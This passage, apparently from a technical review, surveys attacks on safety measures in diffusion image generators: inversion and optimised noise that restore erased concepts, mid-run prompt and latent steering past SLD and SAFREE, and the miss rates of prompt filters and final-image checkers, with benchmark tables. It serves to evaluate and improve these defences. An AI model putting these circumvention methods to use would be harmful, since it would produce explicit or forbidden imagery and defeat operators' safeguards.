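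A user with the right access can run a deterministic sampler's steps approximately in reverse. This is called inversion, and it turns a finished picture into a starting latent that leads back to nearly the same picture. To edit a photograph, people invert it, change the prompt and generate the picture again.

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used inversion to test nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They had white-box access and pictures of six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. For the pictures they tested, they found a latent from which the edited model reproduced the erased content. The reconstructions generally reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels or more, meaning a typical pixel error of at most 6% of the brightness range. For each picture in a smaller set, they found at least ten well-separated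 latents. They concluded that the methods had not removed the concepts from the models.

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase each of the ten object classes in the CIFAR-10 image collection (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then ran an object detector on 150 images per class. The concept reproduction rate is the share of images in which the detector found the erased class. For the unedited model with plain prompts, the rate was 96.1%.

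| Starting noise | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Names the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Inverted with the edited model | Names the object | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Inverted with the edited model | Empty | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted with the unedited model | Empty | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

When the latents were inverted on the edited model, all three methods were worst at erasing the object if the prompt was empty. Naming the object made ESD and Receler less likely to draw it, because the name triggers the erasure. These methods seem mostly to break the link between the word and the picture. UCE gave almost the same result whichever model performed the inversion, perhaps because its edit affects only how the network handles text. With an empty prompt, the edited model would then behave much like the original.

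Weng and colleagues describe the last row of the table as a black-box test because the inversion did not use the edited model's weights. The attacker still has to load the resulting latent into the edited model, which a prompt box does not allow. A hosted editing tool that inverts uploaded photographs would be closer to this test, though its operator would control the inversion and could screen the upload. In both cases the latent enters before step 1, whereas a partly denoised image passed to the edited model enters midway through a run.

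#### Does the model remember the concept?

An inverted latent is computed from a picture of the erased concept and retains enough information to rebuild it, even though it may look like static. In the two-class example, shifting the starting noise by about 0.8 was enough on average to change the result from one class to the other. Inversion builds such a shift into the latent. When the edited model then draws an airplane, it is decoding information that someone supplied, which is weaker evidence that the model retained the concept than drawing an airplane from random noise would be.

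Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to address this worry by measuring how likely their latents were under the Gaussian distribution. They compared the latents for erased pictures with those for ordinary pictures, using a ratio that equals 1 when the two groups lie equally far from random noise. The ratio was only 2.49 for the most successful erasure, so the latents for erased pictures were not very unusual. However, the probability density of standard Gaussian noise depends only on the latent's length, and a latent that carries a faint picture can have an ordinary length. This measure therefore cannot show that a latent is free of the concept.

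They also cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled the squares and inverted the shuffled image on a model that had supposedly forgotten churches. The model reproduced the image, though poorly, at 15 decibels. This result is awkward for them because few people would say the model remembered scrambled churches, which suggests that a model can reproduce an image this way without remembering it.

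Rusanovsky and colleagues reply that the scramble gave a worse reconstruction and a less likely latent, so the test still separates it from a real church. Their figures support the claim about likelihood. The negative log-likelihood was about 23,890 for the scramble and 23,050 for the church, while random latents of this size average about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90. This puts the scramble about seven standard deviations above the average and the church about two below it. *TINA+* (2026) adds that standard inversion alone cannot show that a model has retained knowledge of a concept if even a random diffusion model yields a path that seems related to it.

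Inversion is still informative when its results differ between erasure methods. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, inverted pictures of erased content and found that ESD still encoded the concept, while MACE pushed the path away from it. They then retrained small add-ons on a few example pictures, which requires the ability to change the model as well as its noise. MACE, which had resisted inversion, was also harder to reverse by retraining. On a nudity benchmark, the detection rate rose from 9% to 25% for MACE, compared with 20% to 68% for ESD.

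Although their failure rates are lower, the unlucky-noise experiments provide better evidence that knowledge of the erased concept remains in the weights, because nobody had encoded a picture in the noise. Everything in the image beyond the prompt's description came from the edited model.

Inversion is also less useful to an attacker than a success rate above 90% suggests, because the attacker must already have a picture of the forbidden content and gains little by reproducing it. The greater risk is that they could use the edited model to alter the picture, and a test that only checks whether an object appears does not measure that.

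#### Replacing part of the latent

The M-ErasureBench paper includes a defence called IRECE, which tries to remove the supplied concept partway through the run. At one chosen step, it uses cross-attention maps to find the parts of the latent most closely tied to the erased concept and replaces them with fresh Gaussian noise. Denoising then continues as usual. Weng and colleagues make the replacement at timestep 781 of 1,000, which is about step 11 of 50 and just beyond the early steps. In their tests, replacing those parts too soon damaged the layout of the whole picture, and replacing them too late left visible seams and traces of the object.

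When latents were inverted on the edited model and run with an empty prompt, IRECE cut the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. All three rates remained well above those for plain prompts and random noise. The results also varied a lot by object. With ESD, trucks still appeared in 9% of images and automobiles in 63%.

IRECE has to be given the concept to look for, and it depends on cross-attention, which many newer generators have replaced with joint attention. A hosted editing service could enforce IRECE, but someone running the model at home could delete it like any other filter.

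### Noise found by optimisation

An attacker with white-box access can use an optimiser to adjust the starting noise until the edited model draws the erased concept, without relying on luck or a picture. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to build a defence. Its training alternates between finding noise that brings the concept back in the current model and updating the weights so that this noise no longer works. Each round includes a new search because the previous update may have changed which noise brings the concept back.

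They tested it mainly on SD-Turbo, a one-step generator. Developers can make such a model by distillation, which trains a fast model to match the output of a slower one. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that developers can either distill consistency models, one family of fast generators, or train them from scratch.

A one-step generator has no intermediate latents, so an early-step attack can change only the inputs, which are the starting noise and the conditioning. Safety guidance also has no intermediate latent to correct, and a monitor has none to inspect. IRECE could not work on such a generator because it needs later steps to fill in the part it has replaced.

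The test used 200 prompts for explicit content, first with a fixed seed and then with 20 seeds each. Open-NSFW2 again classified the images. The unedited SD-Turbo failed in 112 of the 200 fixed-seed images and 2,052 of the 4,000 images from the 20-seed run. Each entry below gives the number of failures after standard erasure, then the number after adversarial noise training.

| Erasure method | One seed (of 200) | 20 seeds (of 4,000) |
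|---|---|---|
| AGE | 13 → 15 | 374 → 308 |
| EAP | 12 → 14 | 297 → 168 |
| Receler | 44 → 7 | 675 → 65 |
| ESD | 32 → 31 | 800 → 343 |
| ACE | 27 → 21 | 559 → 206 |

In the 20-seed test, the defence reduced failures for all five methods, by between 18% and 90%. With one seed, AGE and EAP appeared to get slightly worse, but a difference of two images in 200 is well within chance, since a count of 13 has a standard error of about 3.5. ESD's failures fell by only one image with one seed, but by 57% with 20 seeds. On SDXL-Turbo, a larger one-step model, all five methods improved in both tests.

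Komaei Koma and colleagues also tried adaptive noise sampling, which picks the worst of a few random latents, on SD-Turbo. At equal training length, it beat ordinary random noise for four of the five methods, but ACE had 628 failures instead of 559. Adversarial noise training left fewer failures in every case. Adaptive sampling is simpler, but it cannot find weak spots outside the latents it draws.

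They then ran the optimiser against the finished models, using 200 images for each version. The table shows the average Open-NSFW2 score, from 0 to 1, before and after the optimiser changed the noise.

| Erasure method | After standard erasure | After adversarial noise training |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | 0.04 → 0.29 | 0.03 → 0.23 |
| EAP | 0.03 → 0.23 | 0.02 → 0.13 |
| Receler | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
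| ESD | 0.09 → 0.61 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| ACE | 0.07 → 0.43 | 0.06 → 0.16 |

Optimised noise raised the score in every model, including the repaired ones. The effect that remained after repair was tiny for Receler, but the defence hardly helped AGE. An erasure can therefore look nearly perfect with random noise, yet the concept can return when someone chooses the noise. Standard AGE and EAP scored 0.04 and 0.03 with random noise, and both rose above 0.2 with optimised noise. These are average classifier scores, so they do not give the share of images that a person would call explicit.

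Komaei Koma and colleagues note that prompt-only interfaces generally do not let users control the starting latent, and they present their search as a training tool. They tested only SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, so their results do not show whether the same training would protect a generator that takes dozens of steps.

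## What happens when the image is steered after sampling has begun

Someone with white-box access to a generator that takes dozens of sampling steps can also alter a latent or change the prompt partway through, or have another model start the image. Safety guidance corrects the image during these same steps.

### How Safe Latent Diffusion works

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third prediction to classifier-free guidance. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had the network predict the noise three times at each step: without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a fixed text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence and weapons. The sampler then uses

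ε̃ = ε(no prompt) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(unsafe) − ε(no prompt)]

Here γ is the safety term. If it is 0, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The multiplier μ takes a separate value for each number in the latent and depends on the difference d = ε(prompt) − ε(unsafe). If d is below a threshold λ, μ is the smaller of 1 and k · |d|, where k sets the strength of the guidance. Otherwise μ is 0. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two values, but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

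In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, so ordinary guidance at 7.5 gave 0.95. If the network predicts 0.35 with the unsafe text, d is −0.05, μ reaches its cap of 1 at any of the recommended strengths, and γ is 0.15. The sampler then uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.15) = −0.175, so the update reverses direction. If the prediction with the unsafe text were 0.25 instead, d would be +0.05. That is above the threshold in all but the strongest setting, so the result would stay at 0.95 in those settings.

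SLD also has a warm-up setting that keeps the safety term off at the start of the run. Schramowski and colleagues included it to preserve the picture's composition, which a large correction in the first steps could change completely. They recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps, and never more than half the run. A momentum term accumulates corrections during the warm-up and adds part of them once guidance begins, so unwanted content that has formed by then is corrected more strongly.

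The tests covered four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten images for each of 4,703 prompts written by real users. Two classifiers flagged 39% of the images generated without guidance.

| Setting | Steps without guidance | First guided step | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1–15 | 16 | 29% |
| Medium | 1–10 | 11 | 19% |
| Strong | 1–7 | 8 | 13% |
| Max | None | 1 | 9% |

The stronger settings also raise k and λ, so the shorter warm-up is only one possible reason for the improvement. The true rate for Max may be below 9%, because the classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9%.

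In a 50-step run, SLD-Medium is inactive for exactly the early steps and SLD-Weak for even longer, while SLD-Max is active from the start. Under Medium or Weak, an attacker can therefore steer the early steps before SLD guidance begins. Guidance then runs until the last step and may still remove what the attacker added, though Sammani and colleagues' removal results suggest that it has little time to do so.

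### How SAFREE works

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt's embeddings instead of the noise prediction. It first embeds a list of unwanted terms. The combinations of these embeddings form a subspace C, a small set of directions within the embedding space. SAFREE then removes each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining embeddings lies from C. If removing a token moves the average clearly away from C, that token was pulling the prompt towards the unwanted content.

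For the tokens that it flags, SAFREE replaces the embedding p with

p_proj = P_I · (I − P_C) · p

The factor (I − P_C) removes the part of the embedding that lies in C. P_I then projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings, so the network still receives something close to a normal prompt. The other tokens stay unchanged.

The filtered prompt applies for only part of the run. The number of steps is

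n = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

rounded to a whole number, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the projection changes nothing, the cosine is 1 and n is 5. If the two embeddings are at right angles, n is 7, and the largest possible value is 9. The network receives the original prompt for the rest of the run.

Yoon and colleagues do not say whether these are the first or the last steps. They label the starting noise ε_0, which suggests that they count forwards, and a filter that acted only on the last few steps is unlikely to have produced their results. If they count forwards, SAFREE acts only on the early steps of a 50-step run, which is almost the opposite of SLD's Medium setting.

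SAFREE also adjusts the network's internal features. It compares the features produced by the original and filtered prompts, and weakens some of the coarse, low-frequency ones that are stronger with the filtered prompt. This adjustment stops when sampling switches back to the original prompt, because the two sets of features no longer differ.

Yoon and colleagues compared the two guards on prompts for nudity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the attack success rate. I2P is the collection of user prompts from the SLD study, and the other four sets contain prompts designed to get past safety measures.

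| Prompt set | No guard | SLD-Max | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 74.2% | 38.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 47.9% | 28.2% |

SAFREE did better on every set and also reduced unsafe output from Stable Diffusion 3, which uses joint attention. But all of these attacks used the prompt, which was present from step 1, so SAFREE could find the unwanted tokens before sampling started. It could not do this if the attacker introduced them later.

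### When guidance should begin

Developers disagree about which steps to guard. *SP-Guard* (2025) argues for strong guidance early and weaker guidance later, because the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps. It uses those steps to estimate how unsafe a prompt is and sets the guidance strength to match. *SafeCtrl* (2025) suppresses content mainly in the later steps, when its detector can locate the unsafe parts of the image more reliably.

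*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) reports that, in 50-step runs, guidance gave the best overall results when it began at step 15. Starting earlier changed the meaning of the image too much, while starting very late had no effect because the main details already existed. The best starting point also varied between prompts.

According to *VSF* (2025), Ban and colleagues found in 2024 that a negative prompt, which names something to avoid, sometimes produced the unwanted object when applied early. It worked better when applied later, once the latent contained something to cancel.

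The same disagreement arises in concept erasure. *TRACE* (Carter, 2025) fine-tunes a model to avoid a concept only in later steps, so that the layout of unrelated pictures stays intact. It also edits the attention weights, which affects the whole sampling run.

All these schedules were chosen to balance safety against image quality, and any fixed schedule leaves some steps with little or no protection. An attacker who knows the schedule could target those steps. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) proposes an add-on for SLD and SAFREE that uses the current state of the image to determine, at each step, whether to intervene, what to suppress and how strongly.

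### When an erased model finishes another model's picture

Concept erasure has no warm-up, but an erased model may still fail if it receives an image in which the concept has already begun to form. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this with diffusion completion. They ran the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, then passed the latent to an erased model for the remaining steps.

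They erased ten objects, such as a church and a parachute, and three artists' styles. For the objects, they then used an image classifier to check whether the erased object was the most likely label for each picture. The unedited model scored 78.0% when it ran all 50 steps. The table also includes results from their added-noise probe, described below, and from a test of how well each model could still draw things that had not been erased.

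| Erasure method | Prompt alone | After 5 unedited steps | After 10 unedited steps | Added-noise probe | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
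| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the latent after 5 steps is still mostly noise, with a weight of roughly 0.99 on the noise and 0.13 on the picture. That much of the picture was enough for the model edited with UCE to draw the erased object in 42.7% of images. After 10 steps, when the picture's weight is about 0.2, the edited model drew the object four-fifths as often as the unedited model did.

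The pattern fits the parts of the model that each method changes. UCE, RECE and ESD-x edit only the cross-attention layers, through which the text influences the image. Once the latent contains the beginnings of an object, the network can develop it with less guidance from the text. ESD-u retrains more of the U-Net, and its rate rose only from 32.5% to 36.9% between the two handovers, while ESD-x's rose from 37.8% to 54.8%.

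STEREO was trained against hostile prompts, and an attack that optimised the prompt recovered the erased object in only 3.7% of images. Using the unedited model for ten sampling steps raised the rate to 21.2%. Resistance to hostile prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well an erasure works when someone has already steered the latent.

Lu and colleagues distinguish methods that steer the model away from a concept from those that make it less able to generate the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, seems to belong to the second group. It was the most resistant to completion but performed worst on unrelated concepts. STEREO performed almost as badly on unrelated concepts and gave weaker protection.

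Diffusion completion is a good test of erasure but a weak attack, because anyone who can run the unedited model for 10 steps can run it for the other 40 and get the object more often. A later handover also makes the picture easier to finish. If the handover came after all 50 steps, every method would score 78.0%, because the erased model would have no steps left to run. The test shows that early steps can carry enough information to defeat an erasure, but not that an attacker without the unedited model could supply that information.

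Switching from an unedited model to an erased one partway through sampling might have more practical value if a developer released a new model only in its erased form, and an older unedited model produced compatible latents. An attacker could then start a picture with the older model and finish it with the new one, which would do that better than the older model could. Lu and colleagues did not test this, since all their erased models were edits of the model that started the pictures.

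### Adding noise during sampling

In the added-noise probe, Lu and colleagues add extra random noise to the latent after each denoising step. An erasure may have blocked only the usual route to a concept, and random changes might push the latent onto another one. The probe requires control of the sampler, but not an unedited model or a picture of the concept.

The results differ from those for diffusion completion. Task Vector, which subtracts a learned change from the weights, did worse with added noise (11.0%) than after 10 unedited steps (6.1%). STEREO did better with added noise (1.1%) than after 10 unedited steps (21.2%). A developer who used only one of these tests could easily choose the wrong method.

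Normal amounts of noise are enough to produce much of the effect. With a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, recognition was already 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. The probe raised these figures to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%. A developer who tests an erased model only with a deterministic sampler may therefore greatly underestimate how often ordinary users will see the concept.

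For each prompt in the probe, Lu and colleagues generated 24 images with different amounts of noise and kept the one that best matched the concept according to CLIP, a model that scores how well images match text. If each image independently had a 1% chance of showing the concept, the chance of at least one success in 24 would be 21%. Repeated attempts alone could therefore explain much of ESD-u's rise from 1.0%. The probe also adds noise throughout the run, so it cannot show whether the early steps matter more than the later ones.

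### Switching the prompt and changing the latent

Han and Lee tested safety guidance directly in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps and 200 prompts from the sexual category of I2P. Each run began with a harmless prompt that described the same person and scene as the unsafe prompt. Partway through, they switched to the unsafe prompt and simultaneously added a small perturbation to the latent. An optimiser had chosen the perturbation to make the final image score as unsafe as possible. Both changes require white-box access.

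The researchers' timesteps count down from 50, so attacks at t = 35, 25 and 15 come after 15, 25 and 35 steps. The table gives the share of images they classed as unsafe.

| Defence | No attack | After 15 steps | After 25 steps | After 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| SLD-Max | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 62% | 68% | 63% |
| PurifyGen | 22% | 64% | 69% | 62% |
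| UCE | 23% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| RECE | 30% | 56% | 61% | 57% |
| Han and Lee's defence | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |

Han and Lee call the first attack "early-stage", but it comes 30% of the way through the run, after the early steps have ended. The unsafe rate peaked with later attacks, after 25 steps for most of the defences and the unguarded model, and after 35 steps for SLD-Max and Han and Lee's own defence. With 200 images, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that earlier attacks are stronger.

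The unguarded model also became less safe under attack, so part of each increase is unrelated to the guard. A fairer measure is the share of unsafe images a defence prevents. Without an attack, SLD-Max halved the rate of unsafe images, from 44% to 22%. With an attack after 15 steps, it cut the rate by only 15%, from 60% to 51%. SAFREE also roughly halved the rate without an attack, but gave no benefit with one. The unguarded figure of 60% is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 68% for the same condition. If 68% is correct, SLD-Max prevented a quarter of the unsafe images and SAFREE about a tenth.

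#### What caused the increase

Han and Lee changed the prompt and the latent together and report no results for either change alone. The prompt switch probably contributed more to the attack made after 15 steps than to the one made after 35. In Sammani and colleagues' experiments, switching prompts to add something as small as an accessory worked less than half the time once the run was about 60% complete, and Han and Lee's last attack comes at 70%.

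The "no attack" column doesn't show what caused the rise from 44% to 60%. Its figures match the paper's main results for the same category, in which the unsafe prompt was present from step 1. Withholding that prompt for 15 steps should not, by itself, make the images less safe than using it throughout, so the rise must have another cause, such as the perturbation or a difference between the two sets of prompts, since the main test used only 100 per category. Such a large effect from the perturbation would be surprising, because it was tiny compared with the latent.

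The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. The optimiser searched for perturbations that raised the final image's unsafe score, and the evaluation used a similar score to classify images as unsafe. Some perturbations may have exploited quirks of the classifiers without making the image look much more unsafe to a human viewer.

#### Whether the guards were working

It is unclear from the appendix whether SLD or SAFREE processed the new prompt after the switch. This matters most for SAFREE, which checks the prompt for unwanted tokens. If it had processed only the harmless prompt, it would have found nothing to filter, and the unsafe prompt would have reached the network unchanged. Even if it had processed both, its filter would have ended by about step 9 on the forward reading of its formula, well before the first attack. Either way, SAFREE would have been inactive during the attacks, which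 would explain why its results are so close to those of the unguarded model.

The SLD-Max result is more informative. Han and Lee attribute its weakness to SLD making its correction before the attack. In the original algorithm, however, SLD recalculates its correction at every step, and the Max setting has no warm-up. If Han and Lee ran it that way with the new prompt, SLD was active for 35 steps after the first attack and still prevented little of the unsafe output.

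UCE and RECE avoid this uncertainty because their edits change the weights and so apply to whatever prompt the network receives. UCE prevented 48% of the unsafe output without an attack, but only 13 to 19% with one. This agrees with the diffusion-completion test, in which UCE also failed once the image was partly generated. In that test, Lu and colleagues supplied a latent that already contained the concept, whereas Han and Lee's run began with a harmless version of the scene.

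Han and Lee's own defence, a small trained controller that checks the image every five steps, worked best. It prevented more than half of the unsafe output after the first two attacks but only 26% after the last, when few steps remained for a correction. Attacks designed to fool the controller's detector raised the unsafe rate from 28% to 31%, and attacks designed to defeat the whole controller raised it to 35%. Han and Lee measured these rates with a classifier that they had not used in training.

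Anyone who can run this attack on an openly released model could also switch off every defence in the table except UCE and RECE. The other defences would matter mainly in a hosted service where an attacker could alter the latent or prompt but not switch them off.

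## Whether prompt filters and final-image checkers are weakened

Prompt filters and final-image checkers both work outside the sampler. Early-step steering does not change how either works, but it can still increase the number of unsafe images that get through.

### Why steering goes around a prompt filter

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe a common type of prompt filter. It converts the prompt p into an embedding f(p), compares this with the embeddings of a stored list of unsafe prompts, and blocks the request if

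similarity(f(p), f(p*)) > τ for any unsafe prompt p* on the list

where τ is a threshold. (The printed formula has the inequality the other way round, which would suit a distance rather than a similarity.) The starting noise does not appear anywhere in the formula, so two requests with the same prompt get the same decision whatever noise follows. SafeGuider's score also depends only on the prompt.

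Steering the noise therefore doesn't change how accurately the filter judges prompts, but it makes the prompt a worse predictor of whether the image will be safe. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless prompts and its filter wrongly blocks 10 of them. With random noise, perhaps one of the other 990 produces an unsafe image. If an attacker chose the noise so that 300 of those 990 produced unsafe images, the filter would still block the same 10 prompts and pass the rest.

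A filter that is better at catching hostile prompts has no advantage against early-step steering when the prompt is harmless, because every filter should let that prompt through. The choice of filter does matter for prompts written to evade filters. When Qi and colleagues tested several filters with prompts of this kind, the attacks succeeded between 2.06% and 99.16% of the time against commercial filters and at most 5.48% of the time against SafeGuider.

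Steering through the prompt is different, because the text has to reach the network. In Han and Lee's mid-run test, the unsafe prompt arrived after sampling had begun, so a filter that ran only once, before sampling, would have missed it. An operator could close this gap by filtering every prompt the network receives.

### What steering can change at the final check

A final-image checker treats identical images alike, however they were made. An unsafe image reaches the user only if the generator makes it and the checker misses it:

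share of outputs that are unsafe and delivered = P(unsafe) × P(missed, given unsafe)

Early-step steering can raise the first factor, but it raises the second only if steered images are more often of a kind the checker misses.

The first factor alone can greatly increase the number of unsafe images that reach users. If 2% of outputs are unsafe and a checker misses 29% of those, about 0.6% of all outputs are unsafe images that reach the user. If steering makes 60% of outputs unsafe and the checker still misses 29% of them, that figure rises to 17.4%, a 30-fold increase with no change in the checker's accuracy.

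### The original Stable Diffusion checker

To tell whether steering could also raise the miss rate, we need to know what checkers miss. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how the checker for Stable Diffusion 1.4 operated from its code. It used CLIP to convert the finished image into an embedding e, then compared this with 17 stored embeddings c_i, each of which represented an unwanted concept. It blocked the image if

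cos(e, c_i) > τ_i for any i from 1 to 17

Each concept had its own threshold τ_i. Three further embeddings represented children. If an image was close to any of these, the checker became stricter by lowering all 17 thresholds.

The developers had published the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sexual content. The checker therefore did not cover violence or gore, and an obviously violent image could pass without any steering.

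The checker could also miss unsafe images in the category it did cover, because the embedding summarises the whole image and harmless surroundings dilute the signal from an unsafe part. If the two contributed equally to the embedding and pointed in perpendicular directions, the similarity to the unsafe concept would fall from 1 to about 0.71. Unexpected associations in CLIP also caused the checker to block harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump at a swimming pool, but none when Rando and colleagues substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

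(Qi and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 1.4 came without built-in safety measures. Both accounts can be right, because the checker was separate code that ran after the model.)

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) later tested this checker on about 10,000 labelled images. For sexual content, its F1 score was 0.833 on real photographs but 0.727 on generated images. F1 combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that are correct. Classifiers trained on photographs tended to miss unsafe generated images in artistic styles or grid layouts. To test this, Qu and colleagues made 153 altered versions of 17 unsafe photographs and checked by hand that the unsafe content was still present. Three classifiers generally did worse as the artistic style became stronger or the grid became finer.

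This matters for early-step steering because the first steps determine much of the image's layout and style. An attacker might steer towards compositions that the checker misses more often, and so raise the miss rate without targeting the checker itself. Nobody appears to have measured this. Better training data might reduce the problem, since a classifier trained only on generated images scored 0.815 on generated sexual content and 0.692 on real photographs.

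### Error rates of current checkers

Newer checkers cover more categories. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a vision-language model that takes an image and a written safety policy, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. The model also returns a score, which lets the operator choose the threshold.

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared ShieldGemma with OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon Rekognition. The comparison used 1,500 images from five openly available generators, with at least four human votes on each image. The table gives the share of unsafe images each system caught at a threshold of 0.5 and, in brackets, the share of its flags that were correct.

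| Content | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) | 20.1% (10.0%) |
| Violence | 68.6% (93.4%) | 63.4% (93.7%) | 37.2% (59.3%) |
| Self-harm | 14.9% (93.3%) | 64.9% (17.5%) | 58.5% (9.4%) |
| Hate speech | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100%) | 56.0% (22.4%) |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 31.7% (9.9%) |

For sexual content, these percentages imply that about 184 of the images were unsafe. OpenAI's system caught roughly 56 of them with one false alarm, while Rekognition caught about 130 with 71 false alarms. Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly unsafe images as unsafe, so the systems may do better on graphic ones. ShieldGemma did no better than chance on sexual content, which is surprisingly poor for a model built for this task, though perhaps partly because of how they ran it.

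Much of the OpenAI system's miss rate for sexual content comes from its threshold. Given one unsafe and one safe image picked at random, the system scores the unsafe one higher about 92% of the time. An operator could lower the threshold to catch more unsafe images, but this would also cause more false alarms. For hate speech and stereotypes, neither of which has a specific category in the system, the figures are 49% and 47%. These are close to chance, so no threshold would help.

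Overall agreement with human judges can hide these misses. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used the Moderation API as its main judge because it agreed best with human labels. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' data, most images were safe, so the same API would agree with the annotators about sexual content in roughly 91% of images even though it missed 70% of the unsafe ones. An attack success rate measured with such a classifier may therefore be too low.

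### Three kinds of steered image

#### An obviously unsafe image

Here the final check should work as well as it does on any other image if it covers the category, but it will still miss many images. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, some of the images that got past all three systems clearly showed self-injury.

The unlucky-noise experiments described earlier roughly indicate how well a checker would catch images that an erased model should not have made. For the model edited with ESD, human annotators found nudity much more often than either classifier did. If the images they reviewed were representative, Open-NSFW2 would have caught at most 53% of the unsafe images and NudeNet at most 22%, though the annotators may have used a broader definition of nudity than the classifiers. The noise in these runs was random, so the misses did not result from an attempt to evade the checker.

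#### A borderline image

Some images are harmful because of the false claims they present. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) tested whether commercial generators would present such claims as visual evidence, and the generators did so in more than 70% of attempts on average. An added image checker based on GPT-4o stopped only 10.7% of the images from GPT-Image-2, 32.4% from Nano Banana 2, 8.6% from Grok Imagen 2.0 and 28.2% from Seedream 5.0 Flash. Direct requests were enough, so an attacker would gain little by steering the early steps. A checker also cannot determine from the pixels alone whether a realistic document or news photograph is false.

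Other images are borderline because people disagree about them. Annotators in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study agreed much less often about stereotypes than about sexual content or violence. Such an image may score close to the checker's threshold, where a small change in composition could alter the decision, and new random noise can produce that change. If a checker misses three in ten such images and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance that at least one gets through.

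Services can limit repeated attempts after a block. Zhang and colleagues argue that an explicit refusal helps attackers by showing them where the boundary between allowed and blocked content lies. Their defence returns an image with the unsafe region edited out, so users are not told clearly whether their request was accepted or refused.

#### An image optimised against the checker

A checker's ordinary error rate is a poor guide to how it handles an image made to fool it. Qu and colleagues used white-box access to classifiers to make tiny changes to images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Most classifiers were easier to fool with generated images than with real ones. Those built on vision-language models resisted better than older ones but were still vulnerable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mirage* that altered reference images can also get unsafe output past checkers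 whose internals the user does not know.

Qu and colleagues changed finished images, and the reference image in Shi and colleagues' attack guides the whole run, so neither result comes from early-step steering. Starting noise seems a poor place to put a fine pattern meant to fool a classifier, because the pattern would have to survive every denoising step and the decoder. Someone with full white-box access could account for those steps, but they could also alter the finished image directly or skip the checker. The method would be more useful against a hosted service, where users cannot alter the image before the check, but they rarely control the latent there.

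### Tests with the final checker switched on

Only one study appears to have controlled the starting noise while a final-image checker was running. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did so by tampering with the source of random numbers in another person's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and reported that 98 to 100% of the resulting images passed the model's CLIP-based checker.

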